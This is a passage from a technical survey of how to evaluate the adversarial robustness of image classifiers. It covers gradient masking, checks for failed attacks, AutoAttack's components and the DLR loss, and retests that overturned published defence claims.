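The choice of attack can also affect close rankings between networks that have not collapsed. In Pan's figures for CIFAR-10, LIET, another single-step method, has 55.97% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 54.63% for NuAT. Under AutoAttack, which uses more than one loss, NuAT has 50.10% and LIET has 49.99%. The 0.11-point gap is too small to establish that NuAT is better, but LIET no longer leads. Testing both networks with the same attack therefore does not guarantee a fair ranking, because the attack may be more effective against one than the other.

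### Larger budgets and other norms

Tests that use a different norm or ε from training can show how far the robustness extends, and they sometimes expose gradient masking that the matched test missed, but they cannot replace the matched test.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) used 200-step PGD to test adversarially trained networks at perturbations larger than their training ε. A CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 was 53% accurate at that budget, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 was 91% accurate at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4.

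Mądry and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their own networks: accuracy declined gradually on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on MNIST just past the training ε. They attribute the drop to the first layer of the MNIST network, which had learned to apply a threshold to the pixels. Because most MNIST pixels are near black or white, a threshold can remove small changes completely. Suppose a filter computes max(v − 0.35, 0) for a pixel of brightness v. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3, and the filter still outputs 0. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise the output to 0.05, which later layers may amplify.

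The drop does not mean that digits become unrecognisable at 0.4. When Shaeiri and colleagues took a network trained at 0.3 and continued its training at 0.4, it reached 90% accuracy at the larger budget. But their networks also appeared to train successfully at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey and no network can do better than guess. PGD must be missing many errors at those budgets. It may also be missing some at 0.4, so the 90% figure may be too high.

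The threshold also caused trouble with ℓ2 attacks. In the early text of their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, kept "quite good accuracy" even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, a change large enough to confuse a person. That should have raised suspicions, because when a network stays accurate even though the digit itself is in doubt, it is more likely that the attack failed than that the network is robust.

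Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same network with many attacks, including the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class and needs no gradients. These are the accuracies at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, which is enough to turn two black pixels completely white:

| Attack | Network of Mądry and colleagues | Undefended network |
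|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 96% | 48% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 88% | 13% |
| Boundary Attack | 37% | 21% |
| Worst result over all ℓ2 attacks | 35% | 8% |

When attacked with repeated gradient steps, the adversarially trained network appears to be 75 points more robust than the undefended one. The combined attacks reduce this gap to 27 points. The invented filter above shows how the gradients could fail. Its output is always 0 below 0.35, so its slope there is also 0. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels well past the threshold, but the gradient doesn't show that this would help.

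In a later revision, Mądry and colleagues accepted that PGD had significantly overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness and suggested that the threshold filters were masking the gradient. They maintained that the network was still more robust to ℓ2 changes than an ordinary one. Schott and colleagues wrote that the smallest successful ℓ2 changes were as small as for undefended networks, but the median distances they reported, 1.4 for the adversarially trained network and 1.1 for the undefended one, support Mądry and colleagues' claim.

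The ℓ0 results were much worse. The median attack had to change only 4 pixels on the adversarially trained network, compared with 9 on the undefended one. When attacks could change up to 12 pixels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 0% and the undefended network's was 19%. Training against small changes to every pixel had, if anything, made the network more vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

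*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) had already reported a similar weakness. The public competition to attack this network limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. Sharma and Chen removed that limit and used an attack that favours a small total change. They found adversarial examples that changed some pixels a lot but looked very similar to the originals, and concluded that the ℓ∞ norm should not be the only measure of how visible a change is.

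None of this contradicts the network's ℓ∞ result. Under all the ℓ∞ attacks that Schott and colleagues ran at 0.3, its accuracy was 88%, close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. But its lead over other networks depended on that budget. Schott and colleagues had built a classifier that models how the digits of each class look and converts every pixel to black or white before classifying. It scored 77% at 0.3 but would have been well ahead at 0.35, because its median ℓ∞ distance to an error was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

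## Telling a robust network from a failed attack

High adversarial accuracy under one attack can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack failed. Comparing attacks often shows which, because an attacker with more freedom should never find fewer errors. Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of such checks from evaluations that later proved flawed. They warn that the checks are neither necessary nor sufficient, so a useless defence could pass all of them.

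It makes sense to begin with the attack's own settings, because an attack that stops too early will spoil the later comparisons.

### Accuracy levels off as steps grow

The tester plots adversarial accuracy against the number of steps. The curve should fall and then flatten. If it is still falling at the last step, the attack stopped too soon and the reported accuracy is too high. For a quicker check, the tester can double the number of steps and look for new errors. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, though they cite work that needed a million steps.

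Too few steps can hide an almost complete lack of robustness. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained a small MNIST network in ten ways and attacked each version with PGD at ε = 0.3. One version, IG-Norm, came from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Its training loss penalises changes in a map of how much each pixel contributes to the prediction. These are the accuracies on 200 test images for three of the ten:

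| Training | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Regularised (IG-Norm) | 97.0% | 90.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | 97.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Under a 10-step attack, the regularised network's accuracy is only 4 points below that of the adversarially trained one. Under a 100-step attack, the regularised network classifies only one of 200 images correctly. Doubling the steps to 200 changes nothing, so the 100-step attack passes the check that the 10-step attack badly fails.

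The reason is probably that the attack could not move pixels far enough in 10 steps. Boopathy and colleagues give a step size of 0.01 for training on MNIST and for a separate attack on the maps, but not for this test. If they used 0.01 here too, 10 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.10. An attack would need 30 steps to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, 0.30 away, and 60 steps to move it there from the opposite limit.

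Their other results fit this explanation. They also ran 200 steps at ε = 0.1, and the regularised network's accuracy was 89.5%, against 90.5% for 10 steps at ε = 0.3. The two figures are within a point for eight of the ten networks and differ by at most 3.5 points, so the 10-step attack was in effect a test at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 their training steps were 2/255, so 10 steps could cross the whole ball of radius 8/255, and going from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by at most 4 points on any network.

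Nothing here suggests that the regularised network masks its gradients. The short attack simply never got far enough to find the errors.

A network with masked gradients can easily pass the step check. If the gradient is zero, PGD stays at its starting point and the curve is flat from the first step, so a flat curve is reassuring only if the attack's loss rose before levelling off. Even then, the network may not be robust. PGD on cross-entropy levelled off against the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, but changing the loss nearly halved the accuracy.

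### Accuracy reaches zero as ε grows

Accuracy should never rise as ε grows, and should eventually fall to zero, because every image the attacker may use at one value of ε is available at any larger value. At ε = 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so a network can be right on at most 10% of a test set with ten equal classes. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship, so an adversarial example exists, and if the network still classifies any image correctly, the attack has failed to find one.

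Some robustness claims are impossible at smaller budgets too. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no network can have a median robust distance above 9.

The tables of Boopathy and colleagues contain several small failures of this check under 200-step PGD. On MNIST, one defended network was 93.5% accurate on clean images but 94.5% accurate at ε = 0.05. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy rose from 3.0% at 6/255 to 4.0% at 8/255. A network's true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so the attack must have missed some adversarial examples in both cases. A tester can prevent such a rise by keeping every adversarial example found at a smaller ε and counting it at the larger ones. The undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 6.0% at 6/255 and stayed there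 up to 10/255. Twelve of the 200 images survived every increase, which is odd for an undefended network. The attack may have been stuck on them, perhaps because very confident predictions left it with no usable gradient. These failures are too small to affect the paper's conclusions.

A network with masked gradients may still fall to zero accuracy as ε grows. Testers usually increase the step size along with ε, and a larger step can cross a flat region of the loss where a smaller one would get stuck. The attack can then succeed at a large ε but fail at 8/255, the budget of interest. Raising ε is therefore better at exposing an attack that never works than one that fails only at that budget.

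### Several steps beat one

FGSM's altered image lies inside the ball that PGD searches, so PGD should find at least as many errors. If it finds fewer, it may be stuck at a poor local maximum, or its steps may be too short to use the whole budget, as in the security-data study by Rajhans and Khawarev. Plotting the loss at each step for one image helps to distinguish these causes. If the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step may help. If it climbs steadily until the run ends, the attack needs more steps or longer ones.

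Comparing a single-step attack with a longer one is informative only if the single step uses the full ε. Boopathy and colleagues cite the fall in accuracy from 1 step to 200 as evidence that their networks do not mask gradients. But if each step was 0.01, the first column of their table gives accuracy after a change of 0.01, not after FGSM at ε = 0.3. The undefended network's 99.0% accuracy in that column also suggests a tiny step. Almost any longer attack would reduce accuracy more than a step that small.

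A failed attack can pass this check in other ways. On a network with zero gradients, FGSM and PGD both leave the original picture unchanged, so they tie. On the regularised network, the 10-step attack beat the single-step attack by 6.5 points but missed nearly every error. A network that has gone through catastrophic overfitting also passes by a huge margin, but that result is correct because PGD does find its errors.

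### Attacks with gradients beat attacks without

A white-box attacker can do everything that an attacker without gradients can do, and more. If the attack without gradients finds more errors, the gradients are probably misleading. Testers have several such attacks to choose from:

- Score-based attacks estimate the slope of the loss from the network's outputs at nearby points.
- Label-only attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, use nothing but the predicted class.
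- Transfer attacks make adversarial examples on another network and try them on the defended one.
- Random sampling tries many points in the ball, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand for each of about a hundred images.

Averages can hide a problem, so the tester should compare the attacks image by image. A gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where PGD fails. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues failed this check under ℓ2 changes, where the Boundary Attack found far more errors than repeated gradient steps.

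This check catches many masked networks that pass the earlier ones, but only if the attack without gradients is strong. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, a score-based attack, against an undefended ImageNet network. The network's accuracy was 29% with 256 random directions per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. On a masked network, SPSA with only 256 directions might be too weak to beat the gradient-based attack, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the gradients were working well.

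Some defences also interfere with attacks that don't use gradients. A network that outputs only rounded probabilities gives a score-based attack little information, though a label-only attack doesn't need the probabilities. Randomised networks are harder to attack without gradients, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues knew of no gradient-free attack that did well against them.

### Restarts change little

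If accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds random starts, the result still depends on which starts were drawn, and a few more would lower it again. Carlini and colleagues say at least 10 starts have worked well in the past. They think running this check once is enough, without repeating the restarts in every later experiment.

A drop in accuracy when an attack uses more random starts doesn't prove gradient masking. Extra starts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but no one has shown that its ℓ∞ robustness is false. The drop means only that one start was too few to measure accuracy precisely.

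Accuracy that barely changes with more steps or restarts doesn't prove robustness. If the gradient is zero throughout the ball, each PGD run ends at its random starting point, so 10 restarts amount to 10 random guesses. Defensive distillation can produce a network like this, which could pass the checks on steps and restarts and have the same accuracy under single-step and iterative attacks. Detecting the problem would then require the growing-ε check or a strong gradient-free attack.

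When a check fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest taking the defence apart to find the cause. For a randomised network, the tester can fix the random choice and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness. For a defence with several components, the tester can remove those meant to provide robustness and attack what is left, which should be easy to fool.

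### Three investigations from 2018

Three groups examined published defences with this kind of suspicion in 2018. Uesato and colleagues first asked which evaluations would have missed adversarial examples if they existed. They chose several defences that they expected to hide errors from the original attack, and also included adversarial training, which they did not expect to do so. They attacked each defence on 1,000 random test images, except PixelDefend, for which they used 100 because it is slow.

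Where gradients were unavailable they used SPSA. It picks a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each value in the picture, and measures the attacker's objective J a short distance h away in both directions:

g = v · [ J(x + hv) − J(x − hv) ] / 2h

The average of g over many random lists estimates the gradient, and it can be useful even when the exact gradient is zero. Suppose a defence rounds each stored value to the nearest multiple of 4. A tiny change to a value of 121 has no effect, because the rounded value stays at 120. But a probe of 2 in each direction gives 119 and 123, which round to 120 and 124, so J can change. However, with 8,192 lists per step and up to 100 steps, the attack may need about 1.6 million passes through the network for one image.

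On ImageNet, at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, three defences lost practically all their accuracy:

| Defence | Original type of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression before classification | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% |
| A trained network that removes the perturbation | 75% | 0% |

Only the JPEG defence needed SPSA. For random resizing, Uesato and colleagues made a new random choice at each gradient step, so that the attack targeted the defence's average behaviour. The denoising network is differentiable, so plain PGD on the denoiser and classifier together was enough to reduce accuracy from 75% to zero. The original "white-box" test had generated its adversarial examples on the classifier alone.

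A method for detecting adversarial examples also failed. It flagged images to which a model of natural images assigned low probability, and it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of clean images. When the attack was also designed to raise each image's probability under that model, the detector caught none.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network gave a very different result. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images, about two in the sample. This is the result to expect when a robust network is tested with an attack that doesn't use gradients. Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive, which is fair for one comparison, but SPSA had broken other defences by finding errors that other attacks missed, and it found almost no such errors here.

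In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested all nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within each defence's own threat model.

The attacks depended on the cause of the masking. When part of the network had no usable derivative, the attack ran that part normally on the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that only cleaned up the image, the approximation could simply return its input unchanged. When the network made random choices, the attack averaged the gradient over many of them. When a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, the attack searched over a different variable that avoided the chain.

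Thermometer encoding is an example of a defense without a useful derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The designers built a special attack for the encoded values, used it for adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30% with an attack that approximated the jumps with a sloping function.

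| Defence | Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Earlier figure | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

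The PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was the defence that held. When Athalye and colleagues retested it, its accuracy was no lower than in the original paper. Athalye and colleagues add that the original evaluation had already included all their tests for masking. Auto-PGD later lowered the measured accuracy only slightly.

Cascade adversarial training also held up under attack, but its claimed accuracy was much lower. It trains partly on adversarial examples from an earlier network and reaches 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget, where PGD adversarial training scores over 70%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, probably because the network had learned to resist a weak attack, which is also why FGSM training fails.

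A reader could have spotted the problem with the thermometer result without running any experiments. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network, so the attack with full access to the network was weaker than the one with no access.

The third investigation examined a single defence, adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network on adversarial examples and penalises differences between the logits for a clean image and its adversarial version. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) claimed the best white-box accuracy on ImageNet at the time, 27.9% under PGD. A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced that accuracy to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

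Engstrom and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing with targeted attacks, as the original threat model required. Causing one particular wrong class is harder than causing any error, so an untargeted attacker could do at least as well with the same images. They also plotted the loss around individual images and the paths that attacks took across it, and suggest such plots as a further way to examine a defence. Both adversarial logit pairing and thermometer encoding included adversarial training, so including it doesn't guarantee that a defence is sound.

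### Indicators of attack failure

The five checks require judgement, and later authors often skipped them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to automate part of the checking. Each of their six indicators is 1 for an image if it detects a particular fault in the attack and 0 otherwise.

| Fault | The indicator is 1 if | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
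| Unavailable gradient | the gradient is exactly zero or causes an error | approximate the derivative of the faulty part |
| Unstable loss | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | an earlier picture fooled the network but the last one does not | keep the best picture |
| Incomplete search | the last 10 steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | more steps or larger ones |
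| Failed transfer | the picture fools the substitute network used by the attack but not the real one | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unreachable error | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

The tester computes the first two checks on a small random sample before running the full attack, since a bad gradient would make the full run pointless. The tester computes the next three after the attack and, if any of them is 1, repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and nothing else explains the failure, the tester runs the unlimited attack.

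Suppose an attack minimizes a loss, and the best value so far falls from 3.00 to 0.55 in the first 90 steps and to 0.50 by step 100. The last 10 steps account for 0.05 of the total improvement of 2.50, or 2%, so by this indicator the search is incomplete. If the loss never changes, the formula divides zero by zero, which is another reason to check the gradient first.

Silent success is common. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementation of Torchattacks and in the three libraries that Doldo and colleagues later examined. AutoAttack has a related fault. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, which is useless to a tester who wants to try the attack's output on another network.

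Some remedies are easier to automate than others. Software can save the best picture automatically, but it can't easily find a better loss or build an adaptive attack. Someone has to design an adaptive attack for the particular defence, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did for thirteen of them. Six zeros rule out only six known faults in the attack. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, where passing every test does not prove that a program has no bugs.

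### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to deliberately create an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Carlini and colleagues had similarly recommended trying new attacks first on a network known to be vulnerable. But an attack may succeed on that network and fail on the defended one, whose gradients are different.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a modified version of the defended network that is built to have an adversarial example. They keep the network's earlier layers and replace the final one with a new layer that has only two classes. For each test image, they train the new layer to put the original and randomly chosen nearby images in one class, and an image near the edge of the ε ball in the other. This ensures that an adversarial example exists within the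 budget. The tester then runs the same attack as in the original evaluation. If it fails, the attack is too weak for the network's earlier layers, so its failure on the full network is little evidence of robustness.

For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack from the original evaluation failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it.

The planted example must be hard to find, so the tester should run random sampling as a comparison. If random sampling also finds the example, the attack's success means very little. Success on a hard example is still limited evidence that the attack works on the original network, because the test replaces the final layer and would miss a fault there, such as very large logits. The real adversarial examples may also be harder to find than the planted one.

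### Errors in the arithmetic

Numerical errors can make a computed gradient wrong even when its formula is correct. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network and scales up the rest. Its gradient calculation divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the result explode. They fixed the calculation and averaged each gradient over 10 random choices. Their attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. The defence's own evaluation had used a single gradient step.

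Large logits cause the opposite problem. With two classes, let m again be the true class's lead over the other logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss has two parts, one that lowers the true class's logit and one that raises the other's. Both have size 1/(1 + eᵐ), but the computer usually obtains the first by subtracting the true class's probability from 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to exactly 1 once m is above about 17, so the first part becomes zero and only the part that raises the wrong class's logit remains. Once m is above about 100, the second part is zero as well and the attack stops.

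So a gradient can be wrong without being zero, and the first of Pintor and colleagues' indicators would not detect this. Running the attack in 64-bit arithmetic moves the two limits to about 37 and 740. This is slower, but it is needed only for a sample of the surviving images. If the attack now succeeds on some of them, the original figure was partly an effect of rounding. PGD on the CW loss takes less computation and tests for the same problem, since it uses the logits directly and never computes the probabilities.

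### Following the attack step by step

The path that an attack takes might also show how robust a network is. Durgule, an independent researcher, tested this idea in 2026 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The study compared an undefended network with two adversarially trained ones, using PGD-20 with three restarts to measure accuracy:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
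|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded the loss, gradient and prediction at every step of a single run for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, even though their accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 60 percentage points apart. This is Durgule's main reason for calling the loss curve a poor guide to robustness.

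The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison supports it only weakly. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. A fair test would compare the curves at ε = 0.2.

Durgule measured the cosine between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust at the larger budget despite its less consistent gradients, so a tester should not treat consistent gradients as a sign of robustness or inconsistent ones as proof of masking.

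The number of steps to the first error separated the networks more clearly, but partly because the chart also counts the images still classified correctly after all 20 steps, which is what adversarial accuracy measures. The timing of the errors is more useful for judging the attack. If most errors come in the first few steps and almost none near the end, a longer run would probably find few more, but if they are still appearing at steps 18, 19 and 20, the attack has stopped too soon.

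## Adding stronger and more varied attacks

Even a well-run attack misses some adversarial examples, and two attacks rarely miss all the same ones. A tester can run several attacks under the same threat model and count an image as an error if any of them fools the network, which is also the rule for combining restarts. In this invented example, a network classifies ten unaltered images correctly:

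| Image | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss | Attack without gradients | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | error | error | error |
| 2 | error | error | correct | error |
| 3 | error | correct | correct | error |
| 4 | correct | error | correct | error |
| 5 | correct | correct | error | error |
| 6 to 10 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

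No single attack lowers accuracy below 70%, but the true worst-case accuracy is at most 50%. Although the gradient-free attack is the weakest of the three, leaving it out would raise the measured worst-case accuracy to 60%, because no other attack succeeds on image 5.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 110 versions of PGD at ε = 0.024, combining 22 losses with five sources of adversarial examples (the network itself and four others). Accuracy was 60.9% under the strongest single version, and 56.5% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all 110. For four variants of adversarial training, this worst-case accuracy was 4.9 to 5.7 percentage points below the accuracy under the strongest single version.

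Most of the gain came from varying the loss. With cross-entropy alone, adding the four transfer attacks lowered accuracy only from 62.3% to 61.9%. Weak individual runs may also explain some of the gap, since Xia and colleagues describe PGD with steps of ε/k, which can only just reach the edge of the ε-ball.

They also looked at the failed attacks that had raised the cross-entropy loss the most. In these, the network spread its probability over several wrong classes, none of which had overtaken the true one. An attack can increase cross-entropy by slightly raising the probabilities of many wrong classes, but the network makes an error only when one of them exceeds the probability of the true class. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class avoids this problem.

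### The four members of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a tester would not have to choose the attacks or tune them. It has four members, with the same settings for every network:

| Member | What it looks for | Uses gradients | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | any error within ε | yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss | one chosen wrong class within ε | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
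| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that reaches a chosen class | yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | any error within ε | no | up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave out 990 on ImageNet.

Auto-PGD on cross-entropy adjusts its own step size and uses the untargeted loss. Croce and Hein included it because cross-entropy is widely used and gave the best results on randomised defences. It fails badly when large logits make the gradient round to zero, so the second attack in the ensemble uses a loss that large logits can't affect.

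That loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max{ zᵢ : i ≠ y }) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the gap that the CW loss uses. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the first class is the true one, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/300, which is the same loss. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. The CW loss is also unchanged by adding a constant, but it scales with the logits, so its gradient could in principle round to zero on a network with extremely small logits.

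For a correctly classified picture the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the network makes an error. The denominator also changes which pictures the attack moves towards. Take two pictures on which the true class has a logit of 4:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.55 | −1 | −1 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 0.35 | −1 | −0.33 |

Cross-entropy is higher when two wrong classes share the probability, while DLR is higher when one wrong class scores well above the other. The CW loss does not distinguish between these cases. Across the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. The average difference between CW and DLR is small, but on individual networks CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

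The targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the target's logit z_t and changes the denominator:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With the old denominator, the fraction would always be −1 when the true class had the largest logit and the target class the third largest, so its gradient would be zero. Including the fourth-largest logit prevents this, but the loss then needs at least four classes.

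On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks. The network of Zhang and Wang had 48.96% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 37.29% under the targeted one. The targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version had five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

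FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is a minimum-norm attack like C&W. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current picture and finds the shortest way to reach it. Suppose the true class's score is 2 higher than the target's, and the absolute slopes of this lead over all the colour values add up to 80. If the slopes stayed constant, moving every value by 2/80 = 0.025 in the right direction would close the gap, a change within the usual budget of about 0.031. Because the real boundary curves, FAB repeats the calculation from the new picture while staying close to the original.

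Multiplying the logits by 100 scales the differences between them and the gradients of those differences equally, so FAB calculates the same step. This may partly explain why FAB works on some networks with masked gradients. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. The targeted version avoids this by considering one boundary at a time.

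Square Attack uses no gradients. It begins by adding random vertical stripes to the picture, then tries changing randomly placed squares, keeping each change only if it brings the network closer to an error. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, attribute its success to a particular weakness of convolutional networks to square patches. They quote median query counts of 24, 11 and 1 for three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 0.05. A median of 1 means the stripes alone caused an error on at least half the images.

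### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran this ensemble on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper on 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. On the remaining network, by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a PGD attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

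These three CIFAR-10 networks, all at ε = 8/255, show a small, a middling and a large reduction:

| | Carmon and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original paper | 62.5% | 55.0% | 66.9% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.74% | 57.07% | 69.62% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 59.54% | 43.50% | 29.73% |
| Targeted FAB | 60.12% | 44.06% | 29.10% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 49.73% | 66.77% |
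| AutoAttack (worst case) | 59.53% | 43.48% | 26.93% |
| Reduction, in points | 2.97 | 11.52 | 39.97 |

On the first two networks, worst-case accuracy is barely lower than accuracy under targeted Auto-PGD alone, so nearly all of the reduction came from a better choice of loss and targets. Combining attacks lowered accuracy more on the network of Wang and Zhang, where worst-case accuracy is more than 2 points below accuracy under the strongest single attack. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy would have supported the published claims of Pang and colleagues and of Wang and Zhang.

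A second network by Pang and colleagues did even worse. Its paper reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, but both targeted attacks reduced it to zero. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack failed badly on at least one network. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy fell short of the best attack on the same network by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. Targeted Auto-PGD was always within 12 points of the best attack, so it is the best choice for a tester who can run only one.

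Conventional adversarial training held up well in the retest. Mądry and colleagues' challenge network lost 3 points, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Nine other CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 scored above 44.04%, and none of them lost more than 4.6 points. But seven networks whose papers had claimed more than 47.04% finished below 44.04%. Croce and Hein conclude that the most robust defences all rely on variations or fine-tuning of adversarial training.

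Wang and Zhang's method lost 40 points even though it is a variant of adversarial training, one whose training attack perturbs the labels as well as the images. A tester therefore can't assume that a network is robust just because its designers describe it as adversarially trained.

Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network so that they could certify its robustness, with a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its adversarial accuracy. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which is therefore at most 0.64 percentage points above the true value. Few other defences allow this kind of check.

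Croce and Hein had to change the ensemble to test randomised networks. They used the untargeted losses, and in three of the nine tests they also averaged each gradient over 20 computations and left out FAB. FAB returns pictures right beside the decision boundary, where a new random choice can easily undo the error. In seven of the nine tests, accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, and for one network it was 9.92% instead of 47.6%.

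### Two of Mądry's networks since 2017

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They had trained both with the method from their paper, but these are not the same networks they tested in the paper, so the accuracy figures differ slightly. Under PGD-20, the CIFAR-10 challenge network has an accuracy of 47.04%, compared with 45.8% in the paper.

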